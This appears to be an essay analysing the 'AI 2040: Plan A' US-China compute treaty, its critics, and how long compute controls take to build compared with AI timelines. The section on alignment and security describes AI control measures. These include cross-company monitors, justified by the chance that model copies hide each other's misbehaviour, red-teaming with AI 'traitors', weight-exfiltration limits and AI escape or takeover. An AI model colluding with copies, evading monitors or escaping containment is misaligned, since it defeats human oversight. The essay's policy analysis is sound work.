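Alignment research is less urgent in this plan than in any of the six earlier ones, because no company is about to build the system that needs aligning. But governments have to prevent such systems from being built for as long as they remain uncontrollable, which could be decades. AI 2040: Plan A, discussed next, doubts that any agreement would last that long.

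### The authors of Plan A, and Greenblatt's part in it

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It has more than a dozen supplements. The group presents it as a recommendation, whereas its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast of an uncontrolled race. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

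The AI Futures Project credits *AI 2040: Plan A* to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 Greenblatt advised putting most effort into Plans C and D, but he also co-wrote this detailed case for Plan A.

Greenblatt doesn't seem to have changed his mind much. In a statement collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he calls Plan A the best plan anyone has written up and says it isn't likely to happen, but thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile. Its supplements include a rough roadmap for Plan C that he helped write. He can consistently think that the world ought to follow Plan A and that the next researcher ought to work on Plans C and D.

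He also thinks Plan A would still help if governments implemented only part of it or did it badly, because verification and strong transparency help a lot by themselves, and a poor version can develop into a better one. The sum over Plans A to E assumed the world either gets a strong agreement or doesn't. If half an agreement removes a good share of the risk, campaigning for a whole one can help in more ways than that sum implied.

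### From the chip factory to a joint ceiling

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario but is not listed as an author, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, alarming new models convince the American government that it is losing control of events. It can't slow down alone because China would carry on, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts, partly because it shares the fears and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Each side expects the other to cheat if it can, so the deal has to be safe for each even if the other tries to cheat.

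The two governments begin with new chips. They tell the few firms that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers, and each government sends auditors to check. Alexander calls this step easy, since the United States already restricts chip sales similarly. The paperwork may be easy, but Chinese auditors would need access to TSMC's chip plants in Taiwan, and both Taipei and Washington would have to be very frightened of AI to agree to that.

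Then they look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and they can trace many of the others through manufacturers' sales records. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them. In an interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 per cent are in large data centres that owners could declare.

A supplement on covert projects, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could secretly keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without being detected. This assumes that the United States carries out its side competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The figure of 98.5 per cent is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the group's own range.

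The same commenter gives the median estimate as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a small share of a very large stock. The group replied that this does not account for the chance of detection. At full speed, that many chips would run at 15 times Aguirre's speed cap, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would use up his training cap in about 19 days. By 2030, a determined government could therefore break his limits with undetected chips. Acting earlier would help both plans because there would be fewer chips to hide.

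Once the governments know where the chips are, they move them into licensed data centres, which the scenario calls whitesites and which inspectors from the other side visit. Monitoring equipment, which Alexander thinks would take one to two years to prepare, shows each country what the other's chips are doing. Kokotajlo puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and expects it to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Each country regulates its own companies and the others check, without a world regulator.

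The final step is a ceiling on what AI systems can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell models, but only up to the ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. They raise it quite fast in the early 2030s and stop in the middle of the decade, when AI is at about the level of the most brilliant human experts.

In AI 2040: Plan A, the world's compute keeps growing throughout. Regulators slow algorithmic progress and let companies get most of their improvement from bigger training runs, because new algorithms can leak to hidden projects, unlike new chips in audited buildings. Aguirre's caps limit compute rather than algorithmic progress.

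| | *Keep the Future Human* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| What governments limit | Operations used to train and run a system | What the best systems can do |
| The world's stock of chips | May grow, but no system may use more than the cap | Grows, in audited data centres |
| Better algorithms | No direct limit | Slowed, and published |
| When the limits end | When someone shows that people can control AGI | Around 2040, if alignment research succeeds |

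In Plan A, compute controls have to come before research transparency, although *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the scenario, treats transparency as the central measure. The countries let one another see all their AI research and use what they learn to decide on the rules. But this openness is worth little if a country can do the dangerous research at a secret site, so governments have to find and guard the chips before they can trust what they are shown.

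### Alignment and security under the ceiling

The safety measures inside the data centres are much like Hobbhahn's first layer, with readable reasoning, monitoring and containment. Alexander doesn't assume the AI systems are aligned. He says the case for safety rests on keeping them where they can't do much harm.

Guards search people for storage devices on the way in and out. The monitoring AI systems come from other companies and countries, presumably because copies of one model might hide each other's misbehaviour. These monitors report anything suspicious to human staff. Researchers and AI systems acting as traitors attack the defences to find weak points, and people deliberately build misaligned models in tightly controlled conditions to see how they behave. If an AI system escapes or nearly does, the humans are ready to bargain with it.

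Alexander also says the network connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Suppose the weights fill 10 terabytes, a plausible size, and copying them has to take at least 20 years. The data centre could then send out only about 16 kilobytes a second, or roughly eight pages of plain text. That might be enough for a research site, but it is far too little for a data centre that serves customers around the world, as these are supposed to. Those data centres would have to protect the weights by checking what leaves the building.

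Alexander acknowledges that none of this would contain a superintelligence. Containment is good enough only while the systems are no more capable than top human experts, and the ceiling keeps them from exceeding that level. A careful company could contain its own models without a treaty, but sooner or later a rival would build one too capable to contain. The ceiling also makes it much less risky for a company to pay the extra that Hobbhahn wanted it to spend on readable reasoning, which it might refuse to do in a race, because no rival can pull ahead.

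The treaty mainly provides time for research. When the ceiling stops rising, billions of expert-level AI systems start working on alignment. At first nobody can be sure that they are doing honest work, so people supervise them as they build somewhat more trustworthy systems, which then do the harder research. Alexander talks of roughly ten years of this work, although the dates in the scenario leave closer to five. He expects tens of billions of researcher-years in total. Two billion systems working at human speed for five years would supply ten billion, so his estimate is at least consistent with the rest of the scenario.

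Measuring it in researcher-years is generous, because people still have to judge whether the answers are right, and there are no more people to do that than before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is extremely hard, expects humans working with AI systems to settle on wrong answers. He suspects that the honest finding would be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would continue anyway. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he says that attempting it doesn't look completely fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether.

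If the research succeeds, people hand some powers over to aligned AI around 2040. Elected and unelected leaders keep control of policy, but an AI system would hold the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them for someone staging a coup. Superintelligence comes next, almost at once in the story, though Alexander attributes that speed to narrative convenience. If the trusted systems said they needed until 2100 to be certain, he would wait.

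### Why not stop for good

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Alexander gives three main reasons for moving on within a decade or two. First, agreements decay. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START lasted for decades but lapsed in 2026, and by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, the danger from hidden chips grows with time, although the group calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so one day a university laboratory might have enough computing power to train a dangerous system. Inspections could then no longer rule out cheating, because anyone might own the necessary hardware.

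He adds a fourth reason of his own. A world without advanced AI still risks nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. As alignment research makes AI safer, further waiting adds less safety, while those other risks keep accumulating.

The argument from decay depends on how fast agreements decay. If an agreement has the same chance *h* of collapsing in any year, the chance that it survives *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

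| Chance of collapse each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 82 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 7 per cent |

If a treaty has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, a 25-year stop is a reasonable bet, and someone who thinks alignment is very hard should probably take it. At 5 per cent, it looks worse than a ten-year plan. At 10 per cent, even Plan A fails about two times in three, so the argument against a long stop also counts against relying on a treaty at all. The two precedents Alexander picks suggest very different rates, and I don't think anyone can say which one a chip treaty would resemble.

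The scenario includes a full stop, called Plan S for "shut it all down". The AI Futures Project says Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. As written, it lets chip factories keep growing slowly under regulation. A commenter on the scenario thinks this is a mistake, because if the treaty failed after twenty years, the race would restart with far more and far better chips. The commenter would shrink the factories and ban research into more efficient chips, so that anyone leaving the treaty would need a long time to restart.

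The same worry applies with more force to Plan A, which deliberately fills the world with data centres. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this dry tinder. If the regime broke down, its members could turn all that compute to building superintelligence at once. The scenario relies mainly on deterrence to prevent this. The two countries arrange to be able to destroy each other's compute, so neither gains by breaking the deal. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier proposal by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and a co-author, who complained that Plan A had not credited it.

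*Additional research for Plan A*, posted by a team member the day after the release, mentions the alternative of limiting compute and leaving algorithms mostly alone, which it says would be easier to enforce. One contributor, who calls this variant Plan A*, thinks heavy restrictions on the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many of the futures he considers. The variant would bring the plan much closer to Aguirre's. It would also make a hidden project relatively stronger, because a given number of secret chips matters more when everyone else has fewer.

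### Better learning algorithms

A persistent critic in the discussion thread thinks restrictions on giant data centres are misdirected, because researchers might find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and Plan A would require them to publish it. The critic would make it a serious crime to share such knowledge with people who lack a security clearance, modelled on American rules about radar and nuclear weapons.

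The group answers that Plan A does slow algorithmic progress. Companies that must publish everything can't profit from keeping a discovery to themselves, so they have less reason to look for one. The critic replies that researchers have mostly given their discoveries away anyway. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. I think the critic has the stronger case on the history. But that doesn't show that banning publication would be better than openness, and the group fairly objects that outsiders need to see the research to judge whether a company's safety case is any good.

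Another participant asked why the deal would last even if the secrecy worked. Both governments would have officials in each other's laboratories, so both would know the dangerous algorithm, and either could run it on hidden machines. The critic didn't claim that the deal would last, and hoped only that the delay would give someone time to think of a solution.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says sudden improvements that need far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but in the past anyone who wanted a better model could buy more chips. Under Plan A, someone who wants to avoid the inspectors has a strong new reason to find methods that need very few chips.

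Plan A's openness also conflicts with the security measures in earlier plans. Bowman listed protecting algorithmic secrets among Anthropic's goals, while Plan A would make them public. The weights would still be closely guarded, so a rival would know how a model was made without having a copy. One commenter pointed out that a government that started with secrecy could switch to transparency later, but total transparency couldn't be reversed if it turned out to be a mistake, because the knowledge would already have spread.

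### A president who might do it

Alexander describes the American president in the scenario as a hypothetical wise statesman. The United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and cheat when it suits them. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asked whether the group meant to persuade President Trump or wait for the 2028 election. The team replied that Plan A probably won't happen on any timeline, because it requires the American government to abandon the status quo, but that they would pitch it to the present administration and to later ones.

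The reply also says that governments will be more willing to act once AI has visibly changed the world, but that by then a hidden project could start from much more advanced models. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding at the leading companies. The team thinks that this is early enough but that earlier would be better.

A reader of the group's announcement argued that if AI becomes the main issue in an election, the candidate with the simplest promise will win, and that promise will be to take over the AI companies. American law already offers tools for this, such as the Defense Production Act. The reader doubts that a government could believe in superintelligence, sign a treaty about it with China and still leave it in private hands. This may well be right, but I don't think it defeats the case for chip controls. A government that owned the companies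 could sign the same treaty, and inspectors would have fewer owners to deal with. Government ownership would, however, undermine the plan's aim of spreading power among many firms.

Others doubt that China would agree. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz thinks Beijing might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz concedes that, if so, there may be no terms both sides would sign, though he notes that many agreements looked impossible until they were made. The scenario tries to solve this problem by having the two countries also bargain over other things, such as their shares of the world's robots.

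Hobbhahn, whose own 2025 plan excluded treaties by assumption, at first thought this plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan. He now calls the plan good and says it deserves much more work.

### Who ends up with the power

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, lists the proposals and calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism, though he accepts that it is meant to prevent that. He thinks the rules violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches, to stop a danger he considers invented. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI systems plausibly inclined to harm people.

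The scope of the controls gives his complaint some force. They start with audits of a few hundred data centres and eventually cover the fastest-growing part of the world economy. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years, and China would have every reason to fear America. So the two countries confine AI-driven industry to special zones, which all parties monitor. People get a great deal in return, including a dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person a year by 2035, a figure I find very hard to take seriously. Mowshowitz also thinks the economic projections are too optimistic, though he believes the plan would survive much slower growth.

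Defenders have a better answer to the charge that a few people would control AI. Under Plan A, many companies in many countries have models of similar ability, everyone can read the research, and people everywhere can use the results. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who doesn't agree with all of the plan, likes this part best. Some of the earlier plans concentrate power much more, because they keep the most capable models inside one or a few American companies, guarded by the military.

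Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, usually distrusts this sort of control. But he thinks deterrence, which lets each of a few governments shut down everyone's compute, including its own, is less dangerous than a switch with which one government could cut off the people it dislikes. He would oppose the whole plan if he were confident that AI was an ordinary technology, and would lean towards it if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, but he doesn't know which is true.

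So he proposes that the two camps agree in advance on events that would settle the matter, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an engineered super-pandemic. If enough of them happened within a set time, people who now oppose a slowdown would become much more open to one. Sceptics could sign because they expect none of these events to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would honour it, since people have already passed several warning signs they once said would make them stop.

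## How many years remain, and how long compute controls take to build

Vitalik Buterin's proposal to agree on warning signs in advance only works if governments still have time to restrict chips once the signs appear. Anyone with short timelines has a simple reason to doubt that they will:

1. AI that can take over AI research will arrive in T years.
2. A compute control takes L years to design, agree on and install before it restricts anyone.
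3. L is longer than T.
4. A control that isn't ready when such AI arrives does no good.

Therefore people should put their effort elsewhere.

Few planners write this out in full, but Nikola Jurkovic (2024) comes close in *Orienting to 3 Year AGI Timelines*. He tells readers that the only work that matters is what must be done before AGI, because "AGI can do the rest".

The conclusion also assumes that the work people turn to instead will be ready in time. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* points out that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely anyone is to have solved alignment, which strengthens the case for buying time over alignment research. If alignment takes ten years and AI arrives in two, alignment research will finish too late, as a slow chip control would.

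### How long each control takes

L is easiest to compare if we count it from the day a government decides to act. How long governments take to decide is a separate political question.

Export controls take the least time to build because they already exist, but making them effective can take much longer. The US rules of October 2022 took effect in stages within two weeks. Nvidia soon sold China modified chips that fell just outside the limits, and the US government took a year to close that gap.

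Governments can also set thresholds for large training runs quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave companies 90 days to start reporting. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The European Union took longer, with duties beginning 20 months after its negotiators settled on a threshold in December 2023. These rules mainly require developers to disclose information, so they restrict little themselves but make later restrictions easier.

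Location checks can run as software on some recent chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could report where some of its newest chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have given the government 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. Most other on-chip mechanisms need new chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows one to two years to prepare the equipment for monitoring a verified agreement. Inspectors would attach it to existing data centres.

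| Control | Time from decision to first effect | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter export rules | Weeks | Closing loopholes |
| Reporting thresholds | 3 to 20 months | Turning reports into limits |
| Location checks by software | Perhaps six months | Covering older chips |
| Monitoring equipment for an agreement | One to two years | Negotiating, and finding hidden chips |
| Mechanisms in new silicon | Perhaps two years, for design | Replacing the chips already in use |

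The two years for new chips are an assumption, and a chip designer in a hurry might finish sooner. The more interesting delay comes afterwards, when the new chips have to replace the old ones.

### Replacing the world's chips

Suppose every AI chip sold from a certain date has the new mechanism, old chips stay in use, and the world's installed computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *n* years, the share of computing power that has the mechanism is

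share = 1 − 1/*g*^*n*.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in early 2025 that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Its January 2026 estimate, which covers all the main chip designers, is a factor of about 3.3 a year.

| Growth in installed compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
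| 2.3 times a year | 57 per cent | 81 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 3.3 times a year | 70 per cent | 91 per cent | 97 per cent |

The world's AI computing power is replaced much faster than a country's cars, which take decades to replace. At any given time, most of that computing power is quite new.

But these percentages don't show how many chips without the mechanism would accumulate while it was being designed. If the design took two years and the stock of chips grew 2.3-fold a year, the stock without the mechanism would reach 5.3 times today's total. Three years after the first new chips shipped, those old chips would be only 8 per cent of the world's computing power, but there would be just as many of them. Today's stock was enough to train today's models, and better algorithms will get more out of the same hardware. Inspectors would therefore need another way to monitor the old chips,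 such as registers and visits. Each year of delay in the design would more than double the number they have to monitor.

Fast replacement also depends on fast growth, and some of the strictest proposals would slow that growth. If governments held growth to 20 per cent a year, only 17 per cent of installed compute would have the mechanism after one year and 42 per cent after three. A government that wants both a limit on chip production and chips that enforce rules should build the mechanism into chips before it limits production.

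L is about four years for a mechanism that covers four-fifths of the world's computing power, with two years for design and two for replacement. It is one or two years for monitoring equipment and a few months for paperwork instruments. Build time is therefore a strong argument against new chips but a weak one against export rules, whatever T turns out to be.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

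In his January 2025 plan, Hobbhahn expected AI systems to complete eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks reliably in 2026. METR measures something close to this with its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, the point at which METR considers its tasks too short for a reliable measurement. Hobbhahn's milestone came early on this measure, though a model that fails half the time isn't reliable and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

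The trend also steepened. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. After METR revised its method in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which implies sixfold to eightfold growth a year.

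Hobbhahn's next milestone, for 2027, is an AI that can replace a top researcher. The most discussed evidence on whether this is near is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

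The estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the information METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

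Human researchers still run the research at Anthropic. Staff using its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but measured progress only doubled. Either they overestimate their own gains or something other than their labour limits progress.

The report led the forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

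| Forecast | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn: AI reliably does eight-hour engineering tasks in 2026 | January 2025 | AI completed half of roughly 12-hour tasks by February 2026 |
| Jurkovic: AI competently does most two-hour software tasks by the end of 2025 | December 2024 | He later called his predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish" |
| Jurkovic: the US government locks down the AI companies in late 2026 | December 2024 | In November 2026 outside auditors still depended on company policy for access |
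| Greenblatt: AI speeds up AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Before METR's report | METR's figures imply about 1.7 times at Anthropic |

Zvi Mowshowitz reports Greenblatt's forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, had expected less. Over these two years, people both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Forecasts about governments were less accurate, at least in Jurkovic's case, and a plan that relies on officials stepping in by a certain date should allow for similar errors.

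### Fast and slow views in late 2026

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Mowshowitz is a little more cautious, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

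Some forecasters give longer timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. Both estimates are older than METR's report, and either man may have changed his since. They also refer to later and more demanding milestones than an automated AI researcher. But *Mother Jones* found that even people who worry about extreme risks mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

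If work began now on the monitoring equipment for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, it would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. The project itself forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by then. In Plan A's scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI automates coding at the leading companies, and on the project's new forecast that starting point may already have passed.

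### Jurkovic at three years and at one

Jurkovic wrote the same kind of post twice, which makes him a good test of how a planner's priorities change with T. In December 2024 his median date for AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. He listed what humanity needed to survive but did not yet have. Companies needed a sensible plan for handing research over to AI, including a commitment of compute to safety work. They also needed better methods for controlling AI agents, and security that could stop a state. Governments needed to avoid a nuclear war and to take over the AI projects at the right moment, with a good plan prepared in advance.

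The list does not include controls on other people's chips. They might have fitted within three years, since everything in the table above except new silicon takes less time than that to build. He advised readers to give less weight to projects that produce results late, and to look for ways to skip the preparatory steps.

In the sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November 2026, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median for superintelligence in perhaps early 2028. He thinks most people without technical skills are working on things that won't produce results soon enough, and that they should instead try to bring about a pause, or much slower development, within 6 to 12 months. He suggests persuading the companies directly, lobbying California, or, if an incident about ten times as bad as the Hugging Face attack occurs, lobbying Washington.

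He wants outside technical researchers to work on "laying the technical foundations for a pause", which includes measuring how companies allocate their compute. This is a modest form of verification, and it ranks near the top of his technical list. He omitted compute controls when three years remained but included the quickest of them when about one year remained. The build-time argument can't explain this change, because it implies that controls should become a lower priority as T shrinks. A better explanation is that he no longer expects alignment research to be finished in time, so a pause becomes the main remaining option, and someone has to verify it.

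His forecasts also moved in both directions. In a note added to the first post in February 2026, he moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. In November, after METR's report, he returned it to about the end of 2027. By his forecasts at the time, a control that takes two and a half years to build would have been ready with six months to spare if started in December 2024, with more than a year to spare if started in February 2026, and more than a year late if started in November. Someone who started in December 2024 and ignored every later forecast would finish in mid-2027, still before his latest median.

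Swings like this lead some campaigners for a pause to argue that a strategy which changes with each new forecast is too fragile to be worth much, and that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner. This is a fair complaint about how people behave, but it helps less in choosing between controls, because a control that takes four years to build is worth less if AI arrives in one.

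### Planning with a distribution

Ord recommends planning around the whole range of possible dates. His example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. Someone who compared those five years only with a median date four years away would decide not to write the book.

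He applies this to Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which gave a 28 per cent chance that AI would reach the level of top experts during the current presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. On those figures, a control ready by January 2029 had a 72 per cent chance of being in time. Kokotajlo would now put that chance lower.

The distribution can change the order of priorities as well as the value of each item. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that work starts in January 2027 and that each control removes a certain amount of risk if it is ready before AI takes over AI research. On the broad forecast, the chance that AI does so is 10 per cent by mid-2027, 55 per cent by the end of 2028 and 75 per cent by the end of 2030, with a median of autumn 2028. On the early forecast, the chances by those dates are 20,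 85 and 93 per cent.

| Control | Ready | Risk removed if in time | Expected, broad forecast | Expected, early forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of companies' compute records | Mid-2027 | 1 point | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Monitoring equipment | End of 2028 | 4 points | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Mechanisms in new chips | End of 2030 | 6 points | 1.50 | 0.42 |

A planner who used only the median of the broad forecast would choose the audits, because the monitoring equipment would arrive a few months after that date and be treated as having no value. A planner who used the whole distribution would rank the audits last. If the equipment took 18 months instead of 24, the first planner would rank it top, while the second would only raise an estimate that was already high. When a plan relies on a single date, a small change in T or L can decide whether a measure is given full value or none.

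On the early forecast, planning with a distribution ranks the controls in the same order as planning for the median date, so doing so doesn't always favour the slow controls. Disagreements about dates, such as the one between Lifland and Ord, therefore affect the ranking, mostly because the forecasters assign different probabilities to the years after 2028.

### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

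Probability isn't the only thing to weigh. If people can do much more good in worlds where AI arrives early, they should favour work that suits those worlds even if they are unlikely. The fullest attempt to estimate this is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note by two researchers who compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For work on preventing an AI takeover, the quantity to maximise is roughly

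Σ *p*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *v*(*t*)

where *p* is the chance that AI arrives at date *t*, *r* is how much the work would then lower the risk of takeover, and *v* is how good the future would be if no takeover happened.

People who favour the early case usually stress *r*, because risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. The Forethought researchers add *v*. Each estimates it by multiplying four probabilities: that nobody seizes extreme power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society then reflects and bargains well. One gets 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other gets 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first researcher's figures are three to five times as high as the second's. But by both sets of figures, preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027.

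Work aimed at 2027 has to lower the risk by about 30 to 50 per cent more than work aimed at later years to be equally valuable. The researchers think people who can start directly useful work today can probably achieve this, while funders should probably aim nearer 2035. They admit that their estimates might have been different on another day, so the structure of the calculation deserves more weight than its results.

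The formula gives a compute control built into newly designed chips an *r* of zero for 2027, because it can't exist by then. Such a control could cover nearly every chip in use by 2035. But the later AI arrives, the less useful the chip supply chain may be for controlling compute. Forethought expects China to be more likely to make its own advanced chips on longer timelines. Ord warns that by 2035 the American export controls may have backfired, because they will have given China 13 years of incentive to build its own industry. Governance researchers had noticed by 2022 that if AI came before 2030, chip production would probably still be concentrated enough to control, but governments would probably not have time to pass strong measures.

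Compute controls therefore seem most useful if AI arrives in roughly three to ten years, when governments would have had time to build them and rivals would still depend on the suppliers. Export rules are the exception, since they are most useful now and probably lose value every year.

### Controls that buy time for other controls

The fast forecasts by Jurkovic, Christiano, and Lifland and his colleagues all estimate when AI will arrive if nobody slows it down. That date is the right T for judging the first control to take effect, but later controls should be judged against a later T, because the earlier slowdown would have delayed AI's arrival.

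In the slower case, the monitoring equipment would be ready at the end of 2028. If AI would otherwise take over AI research at the end of 2027, the leading companies would have to pause for a year to wait for it. During that year, inspectors would have to rely on cruder evidence such as company records, visits and electricity use. That is a lot to ask, since the longest delay any leading company has announced is Anthropic's six weeks. Whether anyone would accept a year's pause on weak evidence is a separate problem from build time, and more engineers can't solve it.

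A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over to longer ones better than the reverse. That seems right for compute controls, because an agreement in 2035 would need the same chip registers and auditors as a hurried pause in 2027. Working on registers and auditors first loses little if AI develops slowly, whereas starting with new chip hardware leaves nothing to offer if it develops quickly. Mowshowitz also wants plans to cover both cases, and calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case little happens in 2027.

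Unfinished work also has some value. In *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that even a very incomplete research agenda gives future AI systems something to continue, so that people don't have to rely entirely on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov is writing about alignment research, but the argument also applies to designing a tamper-resistant chip or a protocol for inspecting data centres, which capable AI might finish in weeks. It doesn't apply to manufacturing the chips or getting inspectors access to the data centres.

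## Whether AI progress depends on hardware

One premise of the argument from build time is that a compute control is useless unless it is ready when AI takes over AI research. Whether this is true depends on how AI improves afterwards. If further progress needs many more chips, companies have to wait for factories to make them, so a late limit on chip production still slows everyone down. If AI systems can keep improving by finding better algorithms for existing chips, most of the progress may happen before a limit on new chips makes any difference.

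Suppose AI takes over AI research at the end of 2027 and a limit on chip production takes effect a year later. If AI progress depends on hardware, the delay allows one more year of growth in the world's chips, roughly a tripling. If progress can continue without more hardware, the advances that mattered may already have happened by the time the limit starts. Two planners who agree on when AI will take over AI research can therefore rank the same control very differently.

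Limits on the use of existing chips help whether or not AI progress requires more hardware, because automated AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips. A company that had to switch off nine-tenths of its chips could run about a tenth as many of these researchers, however good its algorithms were. Software-only acceleration, meaning rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, is therefore a reason to prefer controls on use to controls on new hardware, but not to abandon compute controls.

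In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn assumes that AI progress will accelerate mostly through software. He expects algorithms to improve faster and faster from 2028, with hardware still setting some limits. Tamay Besiroglu argues that a hardware shortage might limit AI's self-improvement. Hobbhahn calls this possible but finds software-only improvement plausible enough to keep his timeline.

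Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough note from the research group Forethought. AI can improve its own software, design better chips, or help produce more of them. A software change can take effect within days, while a new chip design usually takes a year or more to reach data centres and a new factory takes several years. Export rules and production limits can slow the chip design and production loops. The software loop can be slowed only by limits on how people use the chips they already have, such as Aguirre's caps or the audits in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

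### When software research pays for itself

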